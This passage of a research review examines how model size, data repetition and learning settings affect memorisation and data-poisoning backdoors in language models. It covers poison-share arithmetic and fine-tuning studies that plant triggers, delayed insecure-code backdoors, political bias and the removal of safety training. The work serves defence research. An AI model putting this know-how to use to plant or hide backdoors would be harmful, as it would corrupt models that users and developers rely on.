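Going from 474 million to 1.5 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.116 with small batches, but by only 0.012 with large ones. Small batches make gradient steps noisier, which probably makes it harder for the model to fit individual passages. An experimenter who used only large batches could easily have concluded that size had stopped helping. Sample efficiency on a fixed corpus therefore depends on size, regularisation and training procedure together.

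With good regularisation, larger models also gain more from additional distinct text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. The difference in loss between the small and large corpora widened as models grew, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts a constant difference. A formula with the same shape as the one from Videau and colleagues, but based on distinct tokens, fitted these runs and those of Kim and colleagues much better. Xu and colleagues also trained models on copies of each passage with random tokens hidden, and estimated that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

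Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4, use only some of their parameters for each token, but overfitting seems to depend on their total number of parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary models that had the same number of active parameters. The mixture-of-experts models' performance began to suffer at about four passes over the data instead of eight, and by 32 passes they did worse than the ordinary models. Strong regularisation restored their advantage even beyond 64 passes, though no method fully matched training on fresh text.

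The advantage of size may not hold for every kind of data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) studied classifiers for particle-physics data and found that once a model was large enough to overfit, making it larger barely changed the lowest loss it reached when trained on repeated data.

### Repeated text and repeated poison

Repeating a corpus also repeats any poison in it. Suppose a corpus has U distinct tokens, including k poisoned documents of average length ℓ, and the developer makes E passes. The model processes EU tokens, of which Ekℓ are poison. E cancels, so the poison share is

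ε = kℓ / U

More passes over the same data increase the number of exposures to poison without diluting it. In the earlier example, a model with 20 billion parameters needed 400 billion training tokens. If only 20 billion distinct tokens were available, it would need 20 passes. The 200 poisoned documents would then appear 4,000 times in total, but their share would be one token in 100,000, the same as for the smaller model, so dilution would give the larger model no extra protection.

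Developers also repeat some sources more than others. Jha and colleagues note that GPT-3 trained for 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. A poisoned Wikipedia page would therefore have appeared three or four times in training, and a poisoned Common Crawl page at most once.

It is unclear how much each repeated exposure helps an attacker, because there seems to be no published measurement of how a backdoor develops during pretraining on a repeated corpus. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) studied models that forecast numerical sequences. In one model, eight copies of test data within a single pass left a detectable trace, but one copy repeated over ten passes did not. The comparison involved different data and different stages of training,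 so it only suggests that repeated passes have less effect than copies within one pass.

Fine-tuning experiments that measured backdoors over repeated passes had mixed results. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) trained three models that describe computer code for ten passes over data with 0.05% or 0.1% poison. Attack success was generally lower in the first three passes than in the later ones. However, with only five poisoned examples, one model's attack success rate fell from over 90% after the fourth pass to about 25% after the tenth. The study attributes this drop to overfitting, since the model probably memorised the five examples and stopped recognising the trigger in new code. In *Homeopathic Learning*, most runs that updated all of a model's parameters also showed the planted behaviour appearing and then vanishing in later passes.

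Regularisation could help or hinder an attacker. Strong weight decay should weaken what a model learned from a single passage, but it may do much less against a rule that many documents reinforce. In the 200-million-token corpus, one of 200 poisoned documents would come up about every four steps. Small batches might make poisoning easier. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, at 0.1% poison, the average attack success rate was above 80% with one example per batch and below 5% with 32. Performance on clean code also fell with larger batches, so some of the drop in attack success may be because the models had learned less overall.

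## How models of different sizes learn rare material

Average loss is a poor measure of how a model handles rare material such as poison, but two kinds of experiment measure this more directly. One tests how much of its training text a model can repeat. The other inserts new tasks into pretraining at a known frequency and checks which models learn them. In both, larger models usually learn more from the same exposures. But they can be worse at generalising from what they have stored, and in fine-tuning a different choice of learning rates can reverse the comparison between larger and smaller models.

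### Larger models memorise more text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public corpus. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from that corpus and counted the passage as memorised if the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points. They deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample, so the trend with size is more informative than the absolute share.

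Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, which could produce the same trend. To check, the team gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which are similar in size but had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did no better. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40%, so most of its score came from memorising specific text. The GPT-Neo models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in their training corpus. The largest one reproduced 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, so a test with short prompts would have missed much of what it had memorised.

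*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters memorise their training data. It used a loose test of memorisation, the share of training tokens that the model ranks as the most likely next token. On a corpus of 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to reach 90% on this test, even when all the models used the same learning rate. Larger models also memorised more before their validation loss began to rise, so overfitting alone cannot explain the difference.

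*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that, within a family of models, the memorisation rate rises roughly with the logarithm of model size. More capable families did not necessarily memorise more. StarCoder, a family of code models, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%, and the first generation of OLMo models had the lowest, partly because they had trained on a larger corpus.

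In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how model size affects memorisation during fine-tuning. They trained five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, for one pass over a million short sequences, and excluded any sequence that a model could complete before training. The memorisation rate grew as a power of model size, N^b.

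| Fine-tuning text | Exponent b | 95% confidence interval | Increase for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Web pages | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times |

The first two exponents are very uncertain because there are only five model sizes. The larger models memorised most of what the smaller ones had, and more. The 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 93 to 95% of the sequences that the smallest model could.

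Exact recall of web text remained rare, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model memorising only about 0.04% of the web sequences. In a separate analysis of a Pythia model of similar size, Borkar and colleagues compared sequences that were about equally easy for the base model to learn. In most datasets, the memorised sequences shared many more eight-token phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than the others did. Even a sequence that appears once may therefore be memorised because of similar sequences elsewhere in the data. Poisoned documents that all pair one trigger with one behaviour would reinforce each other in the same way.

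These comparisons vary the model and hold the training data fixed. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied both. It pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into each corpus, up to 256 times each. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. When a text appeared the same number of times in both, the models memorised it less well from the larger corpus, where it was more diluted.

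These results suggest that a and b are both above zero for exact recall, using the earlier notation in which the number of examples an attacker needs grows as Dᵃ and shrinks as Nᵇ. They don't show how large a and b are for a backdoor.

### The learning rate can reverse the comparison

Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, which affects how much the models memorise. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on student essays that contained names, phone numbers and other personal details. Pythia is an open family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They scored how well a model's confidence in such details separated essays it had trained on from essays it had not, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

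The 1-billion-parameter model memorised more than the models with 70 million and 160 million parameters at each of three learning rates. But when the team trained the two smaller models at a learning rate of 0.0001 and the largest at 0.00001, the largest memorised less than the smallest. Someone who saw only the second comparison could conclude that larger models are safer, when the lower learning rate caused the difference.

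Borkar and colleagues used the same learning rate for every Qwen model. This isolates the effect of size, but adjusting the rate for each model would be closer to what developers do, so the study's exponents may overstate the differences between separately tuned models.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size across their datasets when training stopped at the lowest validation loss. The effect was clearest in a set of 20 medical cases, each linking an invented patient code to a diagnosis. Scores on this set rose from about 0.3 for the smallest model to about 0.8 for models with at least 410 million parameters, but these results come from single runs on very few cases. When training continued well past the lowest validation loss, larger models generally memorised more.

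The same study found that models memorised rare examples more strongly when these were mixed with ordinary ones, which bears on poisoned fine-tuning data. The team mixed 20 examples whose answer was a random four-digit number into a training set of 2,000. When a model was trained on the 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one pass, because there was no general pattern to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept lowering validation loss for about ten passes, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorise the random numbers. Compared with training on the 20 alone, the mixture raised the probability the model gave to those numbers by a further factor of 66 at 70 million parameters and 15 at 160 million, though results varied widely between runs.

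A developer who stops fine-tuning at the lowest validation loss therefore stops at a point that suits the clean majority of examples. Larger size could even protect a model in this case. In a related experiment, the effect disappeared for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the ordinary examples in one or two passes and so trained on the rare ones fewer times.

### Storing facts without generalising from them

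A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the model applies it beyond the poisoned documents. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested how well models of different sizes extend new facts to related cases. They invented eight entities with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree, so that entities on neighbouring branches shared more properties. The training text stated which entity had which property but never described the tree.

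The training data gave one entity an extra property. The researchers then measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the same property for that entity's closest relative. They subtracted the log-probability of comparable properties of more distant entities, so a positive result meant that the model was generalising along the tree.

They resumed pretraining Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. For 5,000 steps, four of the 32 sequences in every batch contained facts about the invented entities. Given the same injected data, larger models generalised less. The 70-million-parameter model generalised best in the Pythia family, and the smaller OLMo 2 model generalised better than the larger one.

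Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a larger model can store each fact separately before there is much pressure to learn the categories. A smaller model stores facts more slowly, so grouping the entities is an easier way for it to lower the loss. They tested two predictions of this explanation on the Pythia models and found that the larger ones memorised the facts faster and generalised along the tree more slowly. Both results fit the explanation, though something else that changes with size could also produce them. Unlike greater size, longer pretraining before the facts appeared made generalisation stronger.

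If the same trade-off applied to backdoors, a larger model might remember the poisoned documents better but respond to the trigger less reliably in new text. However, a backdoor requires an easier kind of generalisation, because the new prompt contains the same trigger that appeared in the poisoned documents, whereas the related entity had never appeared with the property in question. The invented facts were also not rare, since they made up 2 to 4% of training tokens.

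### What more data cannot teach a small model

Huang and colleagues study rare material through theory and experiments. They start from the part of a larger model's advantage that a smaller model cannot match with any amount of data.

Under the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, a model with 10 billion parameters reaches a loss 0.40 lower than one with 1 billion when both train on 20 tokens per parameter. More data could lower the smaller model's loss by about 0.36, but closing the remaining 0.04 would require a larger model.

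Though small, that remainder is more than 15,000 times the drop in loss from learning the backdoor in the opening example, so it could include thousands of equally rare behaviours. The scaling law does not show what the smaller model is missing, so Huang and colleagues built a simple system in which they could calculate it.

### Features in order of utility

The system learns up to 32 tasks at once. In each task, it takes a long list of numbers as input and predicts other numbers from it. All the tasks share a bottleneck layer that compresses the input to N numbers, where N is the model's width. Each task depends on certain features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature.

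Write π for the frequency of a task, the fraction of examples that belong to it. Write λ for the strength of a feature, the error the model makes on each of those examples if it lacks the feature. Keeping a feature then lowers the average loss by its utility:

u = π × λ

A bottleneck of width N has room for N features, so keeping the N features with the highest utility gives the lowest average loss. More training does not change this ranking. The remaining error on a task is the sum of the strengths of its missing features.

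Suppose task A makes up 60% of the examples, task B 39% and a rare task R 1%. A and B each have three features, with strengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and R has a single feature of strength 1.

| Rank | Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, first | 0.60 × 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | B, first | 0.39 × 1 | 0.39 |
| 3 | A, second | 0.60 × 0.1 | 0.060 |
| 4 | B, second | 0.39 × 0.1 | 0.039 |
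| 5 | R, only feature | 0.01 × 1 | 0.010 |
| 6 | A, third | 0.60 × 0.01 | 0.0060 |
| 7 | B, third | 0.39 × 0.01 | 0.0039 |

A model of width 4 fills its bottleneck with features of A and B and fails completely at R, although one of its four places would be enough to solve R. A model of width 5 learns R, so the critical width for R is 5.

To see why training cannot simply push R into the narrower model, suppose that the model gradually turns its weakest common feature towards the rare one. If the angle of the turn is θ and the weakest common feature has utility μ, the average loss changes by

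(μ − πλ) × sin²θ

At width 4, the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.039, so the bracket is 0.039 − 0.010, which is positive. The loss therefore rises as R replaces that feature, and training reverses the change. At width 5, a model that has learned only common features also holds the third feature of A, which has a utility of 0.006. The bracket is 0.006 − 0.010, which is negative, so the loss falls as R replaces that feature.

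Dilution raises the critical width. If R's frequency falls from 1% to 0.5%, its utility drops to 0.005 and a model needs a width of 6 to learn it. At 0.1%, R ranks below all six common features and the model needs a width of 7. Complexity also raises the critical width. If R still makes up 1% of the examples but its strength is spread over four features of 0.25 each, each has a utility of 0.0025. A model then needs a width of 7 to learn any of the task and 10 to learn all of it.

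Huang and colleagues trained such models at many widths, and the models kept almost exactly the features the rule predicts. When each task had one feature, a model of width N learned the N most frequent tasks. When tasks differed in complexity, the models sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before a weak feature of a more common one, which the rule also predicts.

A backdoor's utility corresponds to the poison share multiplied by the reduction in loss on poisoned text, as in the opening example. In this account, adding clean data lowers the backdoor's utility, and adding parameters lowers the utility a feature needs for the model to keep it. Which of the two falls more depends on how quickly utility declines across the ordinary features of language.

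### How common tasks overwrite rare ones

The ranking describes where training ends up, but a rare task has to survive the long intervals between its examples. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single neuron that two unrelated tasks both need. Let θ be the angle by which the neuron has turned from the common task towards the rare one. Each example of the rare task increases the angle and each example of the common task reduces it. If the angle is small, then after G steps on the common task

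θ after G steps ≈ θ at the start × e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 37% of the angle remains after 50 steps and about two billionths after 1,000. Those were the average gaps between poisoned documents for the smaller and larger models in the opening example. A network with no spare capacity would retain something over the shorter gap and lose everything over the longer one.

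Spare capacity changes this because a common task stops pushing the model around once the model has learned it. Huang and colleagues prove that the total update from the common tasks has a size of at most

2 × √(μ₁ × δ)

Here μ₁ is the highest utility among the common features, and δ is the combined utility of the common features the model has not learned. In the numerical example, δ is 0.109 for a model that has learned the best two common features and 0.0099 for one that has learned the best four. The limit is about 0.51 for the first model, about 0.15 for the second, and zero for a model that has learned all six. A wide model can therefore learn the common tasks almost completely, and updates from those tasks then become too weak to overwrite what it has learned about the rare task.

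To test this, the team withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples in a single batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Narrow models learned some of the rare task from each batch but forgot nearly all of it before the next, while wide models retained enough to build on. Longer gaps made learning worse at every width, but much more so in narrow models.

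Tirumala and colleagues had found signs of this in language models four years earlier. They trained a model once on a batch of held-out text and then returned to the normal training data. The model's accuracy on the batch fell quickly, then levelled off at a floor that was higher for larger models. Some of that difference may come from better general prediction, since the measure includes tokens that a good model would get right without having seen the batch. In their 125-million-parameter model, several exposures in a row raised the floor by around one percentage point, while exposures spread through training raised it by about a tenth as much. That fits with a small model forgetting most of what it learned from one exposure before the next.

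### New tasks in realistic pretraining

Huang and colleagues then tested their account in language models. They trained OLMo models with roughly 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, or about 50,000 steps. They mixed in tasks that a model was very unlikely to encounter anywhere else.

They chose 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens appeared in a row, followed by one of two label tokens that indicated whether the first value was smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token's value was the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half for training and half for testing. To succeed on the test half, a model had to infer the hidden values or something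 equivalent, because those pairs were not in its training data.

Task frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned lower-frequency tasks much better than smaller models. They had lower loss on the training examples and higher accuracy on unseen ones, so they had learned both the examples and the rule. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to solving new ones.

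The gaps between examples mattered here too. When the team inserted the comparison task in bursts of 100 examples every 100 batches, instead of one example in every batch, the models ended with a higher loss on the task. Bursts separated by short gaps made almost no difference.

Finally, the researchers looked for interference in the gradients. They calculated which direction the parameters would have to move to improve the comparison task, and measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with it. A score of 0 means the two directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. They examined only the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the task.

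In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates from ordinary text were almost unrelated to the task direction, with an average similarity of 0.00008 and a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, the average was 0.10 and the spread 0.09, so ordinary text kept changing the neurons used for the task. When a batch included task examples, the similarity of its overall update was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model, but it varied widely from batch to batch in the 20-million-parameter model.

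Every model in the comparison used the same initial learning rate, 0.0003. This avoids the confusion that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe, but a rate that suits a model with billions of parameters may be too low for one with 4 million. Better settings might have let the small models learn somewhat rarer tasks.

### From rare tasks to poison

Applying these results to data poisoning is an inference, because none of the inserted tasks was a poison. They had no trigger, they did not change how the models behaved on ordinary prompts, and nobody designed them to do harm. The inference is reasonable because a backdoor is also an arbitrary rule that a model must learn from scattered examples and apply to new text, and the theory does not depend on who wrote the examples or why.

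The frequencies differ, however. Even at one example every ten batches, a full run would contain about 5,000 examples of the inserted task, twenty times the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. The poisoned documents were much longer than the three-token examples, so the counts are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues also showed the effect of size on the models' internal representations at higher frequencies, about ten examples per batch for the comparison task. They caution that their results do not rule out different behaviour at extreme frequencies.

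The inserted tasks also conflicted with little else that a model had learned, since it had no prior tendency to predict a particular token after two randomly chosen ones. A language-switching backdoor, by contrast, has to override a strong tendency to continue in the same language. That could make the backdoor harder to learn, although it also means that each poisoned document starts with a high loss and produces a large gradient.

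Whether a larger model learns the rule or only the examples probably depends on how often the examples appear in training. In the OLMo runs, the smaller models often failed to learn the rare task at all, so better retention helped the larger models to generalise. In Sobotka and colleagues' experiments with an invented taxonomy, the facts appeared in every batch, so even small models had many chances to learn them. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through pretraining are more like the OLMo runs, while a fine-tuning set with several per cent of poison is more like the taxonomy experiments. Larger size might therefore help an attacker more in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

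The theory also suggests that the effect of model size depends on the backdoor. If a simple behaviour needs only one strong feature, even a fairly small model may exceed the critical width for it, and making the model larger would add little. If a behaviour requires many weak features, a large model might learn it at a poison share where a small model could not. For a given task, all the OLMo models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments measure the advantage of size without the dilution that normally accompanies it.

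## Model size and poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that researchers can train many models on the same one. Every model then gets the same number and share of poisoned examples, so dilution cannot explain differences between them. In the earlier notation, these experiments hold D fixed and test whether b, the exponent for model size, is above zero. (Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data in some fine-tuning runs, but those runs measure dilution.) Larger models often learn more of the planted behaviour, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model family and the attack.

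### An early result from three models

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Tk-Instruct models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The training data covered ten tasks about sentiment or toxic language, with about 500 examples per task. They added 100 poisoned examples that trained the models to treat any text containing a certain phrase as positive. They then put the phrase into negative texts from thirteen new tasks and counted how often the models classified them as positive.

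The 3-billion-parameter model had more than double the misclassification rate of the 770-million-parameter one. The rate was no higher for the 11-billion-parameter model, but it was already close to 100% at 3 billion, so it had little room to rise. Larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach the same misclassification rate.

A second attack, which aimed to ruin a model's output on any task when the phrase appeared, gave the opposite result. Scores on new tasks fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. The drop varied a lot between training runs, from 8.0 to 43.5 points in one setting, so chance may account for some of the difference between the two models.

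### Twenty-four models on the same data

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison, with 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% were poisoned, so the poison count was never above 100. The team studied three threat models:

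- **Malicious fine-tuning:** a customer of a fine-tuning service hides answers to harmful requests among passages from books, to undo the model's safety training.
- **Imperfect curation:** there is no attacker, but a company's training data happens to include one-sided commentary about a politician.
- **Data contamination:** an attacker plants a delayed backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code once the prompt gives a later year.

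Every model trained for five epochs at the same learning rate. The team used a form of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that freezes a model's own parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then graded the answers for harmfulness, political bias or code quality, and a text search detected the insecure code. The main measure, the learned score, is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it. Bowen's team fitted

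learned score = series effect + poison-share effect + β × log N

The series effect gives each model series its own baseline, so β depends only on comparisons between models in the same series. A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. The table shows the results after five epochs.

| Poisoned data | Range of score | β | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
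| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Delayed code backdoor | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in such regressions, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters raises the learned score by about 0.24 for harmful answers, 0.15 for political bias and 0.09 for the backdoor. The effect for harmful answers is substantial, but the effect for political bias was statistically significant only after the fourth and fifth epochs. The p-values may also be somewhat too low, because 24 models from eight series provide few independent comparisons.

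The evidence on the delayed backdoor is weaker. Its coefficient was positive after every epoch but never statistically significant, and the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as the estimate. Of the OpenAI models that the team tested separately, only GPT-4o mini learned this backdoor, at a 2% poisoning rate, and it is presumably smaller than GPT-4o.

Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the effect of model size weakens as poisoned data becomes rarer. After one epoch, it weakened for harmful answers and political bias, but by the fifth epoch this pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for political bias. The lowest share of poisoned data they tested was 0.5%, which is 10,000 times the share for the larger model in the opening example, so these results are of little use for predicting what happens in pretraining.

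### The Gemma-2 exception

In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger models learned less of the bad behaviour. The team had no reason to single out this series in advance, and the most extreme of eight estimates is likely to be extreme partly by chance, so they used a statistical correction that pulls each series' estimate towards the others. The corrected β was −0.063 for harmful answers, with a 96% probability that the true value was negative, and −0.141 for political bias, with a probability over 99.9%. For the code backdoor, the probability of a negative value was only 64%.

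Bowen's team suggest that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's predictions, might explain the exception. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually vulnerable, since it learned more of the bad behaviour than other models of its size. When they left out Gemma-2, the effect of size became significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for a borderline result on the backdoor dataset after the first epoch. This check is useful, but leaving out the series that least fits the trend will always make the remaining results look more consistent.

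The reversal does not seem to extend to the next generation of Gemma models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used poisoned data to make Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters favour particular public figures. The attack worked for more of the 30 figures in the 27-billion-parameter model than in either smaller model.

### Studies without a consistent trend

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of poisoned preference data on 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Preference data consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. One attack made a model mention a chosen brand or political topic when a trigger appeared, and the other made its answers worse, for example less helpful or truthful. The paper compares each poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean data, and concludes that the effect of size differs between model series. The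 table shows results for the smallest and largest models in each series, averaged over four versions of each attack. The first attack's scores are percentage points, and the second's are drops in a quality rating.

| Series | Parameters | Unwanted mentions | Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion → 32 billion | 8 → 54 | 16 → 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 billion → 14 billion | 37 → 82 | 24 → 29 |
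| OLMo | 1 billion → 7 billion | 10 → 15 | 13 → 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion → 9 billion | 11 → 9 | 20 → 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 billion → 9 billion | 2 → 1 | 24 → 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion → 13 billion | 67 → 12 | 20 → 24 |

Fu and colleagues cite Yi-1.5 as a series that becomes more robust with size, but neither Yi model learned much of the first attack. Llama-2 is a much clearer example. But the second attack did more damage to the larger model in all six series. This may be partly because larger models give better answers before they are poisoned, so their quality can drop further.

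Details of the attack often mattered more than size. Attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model had a success rate of 2% for one unwanted topic and 78% for another. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, success rates for eight triggers for the same brand ranged from 5% to 97%. A study that compares model sizes with a single trigger could therefore find a trend in either direction.

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) found no significant relationship between model size and attack success across 12 models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make a model insert a chosen word, such as a place name, into its answers on one kind of task. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack design, the correlation between size and success was 0.05 after adjusting for the other factors (p = 0.13). The type of task, the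 length of the answer and the number of times the word appeared in each poisoned example mattered far more.

But that analysis sorted the models into three size groups and did not adjust for model family. Within families, average success rates on the main task mostly rose with size. In Qwen-2, they rose from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 52% at 14 billion, then fell to 48% at 32 billion. They rose from 34% to 47% in Qwen-3 and from 42% to 44% in Llama, but fell from 38% to 36% in Gemma-2. Differences between families may have hidden a modest effect of size.

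Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, planted four kinds of backdoor in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of model size. A backdoor that made answers strongly negative worked 83% of the time in the smallest model, 5% at 7 billion parameters, 75% at 12 billion and 8% at 70 billion. A backdoor that made a model hostile to a particular person worked 95% of the time in the smallest model and 100% in the largest. Only three of the six models were from the same family, so the study is stronger evidence that backdoors can work at every size than that size has no effect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. After full fine-tuning, in which training updates every parameter, the larger models tended to show the planted behaviour on clean prompts too,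 which makes a backdoor easier to notice.

### Learning rates and training methods

Within each training method, Wan, Bowen, Sun, Hughes and their colleagues used one learning rate for all model sizes, although developers often choose lower rates for larger models. As with memorisation, the learning rate can matter as much as size. When Wan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold for their 3-billion-parameter model, misclassification fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, below the roughly 40% that the 770-million-parameter model reached at the original rate. A developer who lowered the rate for a larger model might therefore cancel out its extra vulnerability, though in Wan and colleagues' experiment accuracy on ordinary tasks also fell by 8.0%.

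The training method can also differ between models of different sizes. Hughes and colleagues updated all the parameters in some of their smaller models but used only LoRA for the largest, because of memory limits. They list the same learning rate for both methods, but LoRA usually needs a higher one, so some of the low success rates at 70 billion parameters could be due to too little training.

Correcting for this is hard because studies disagree about whether LoRA or full fine-tuning makes poisoning easier. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer parameters, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain much of the gap. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that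 full fine-tuning could plant a backdoor in models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters but LoRA could not. The original version of that attack used methods related to LoRA on models with 6 billion to 13 billion parameters.

### Different starting points

Safety training differs between model families, which could create a false trend with model size. The series effect in Bowen's regression prevents this when a family's safety training is weak at every size, but not when a developer gives the larger models in a family more safety training or distils only the smaller ones.

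A study of emergent misalignment, a related problem, suggests that such differences matter. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested for this in 13 models with up to 671 billion parameters. They chose a learning rate for each model and trained a second copy of it on secure code, to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. The first copy's training examples were all insecure, with no clean data to dilute them.

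The effect increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for reckless medical advice. For code, the correlation came mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, which are larger than any in the poisoning studies above. Schreiber and Goldstein note that an earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found a weak trend in the opposite direction.

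Yet two models of the same size differed greatly. On a ten-point scale of alignment, DeepSeek-V3.1 fell 3.74 points further after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The gap was 1.82 points for its base version, which has the same 671 billion parameters but no post-training. The models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, even after adjusting for size. A larger model that refuses harmful requests more reliably may therefore show a bigger change simply because it has more good behaviour to lose.

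The way Bowen's team scored answers could add to this. Their harmfulness score is higher for specific and convincing answers, and their backdoor score depends on code quality. This makes sense for measuring danger, because a vague answer is less useful to a criminal. But if a small and a large model comply equally often, the large one will probably score higher. Their main measure also compares each model with itself before any fine-tuning, so it includes any effect of the clean examples. That effect is not always negligible, since OpenAI's safety checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that the team had fine-tuned only on passages from books.

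None of these studies controls for the greater knowledge that larger models bring to fine-tuning, which can help them generalize from the poisoned examples. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, the ten poisoned examples mentioned only seven different years, but the models inserted an average of 39 different years into their answers. They had learned to mention a year from a certain period, which required already knowing which years belonged to it. When the poison used celebrities' names, the models mostly repeated the few names it contained. One way to control for knowledge would be to stop a large model's pretraining early, when its loss matches that of a fully trained small model, and then fine-tune both on the same poisoned data.

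### Faster learning or a special weakness

Wan and colleagues connected their result to the sample efficiency that Kaplan and colleagues had described. Bowen and colleagues consider that explanation and also suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. Either explanation would produce the same results in an experiment that tests only poisoned data. Suppose a larger model needs 50 examples to learn any new behavior and a smaller one needs 100. With 50 poisoned examples, the larger model will look more vulnerable, although it would have learned a harmless behavior from 50 examples just as quickly.

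Bowen's team propose testing whether the effect of size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. Using k*, the number of examples needed for a chosen success rate, one could calculate

(k* in the small model / k* in the large model, for the poison) ÷ (the same ratio for a harmless rule)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the larger model learns everything faster to the same degree, while a ratio above 1 would suggest a particular weakness to poisoned data. The harmless rule would have to be as rare as the poison and conflict as much with the model's existing behavior. Otherwise, a difference in how hard the two are to learn could be mistaken for an effect of harmfulness. These studies mostly report success at a few fixed amounts of poison, not k* at each model size, so they do not provide this ratio or a value for b.

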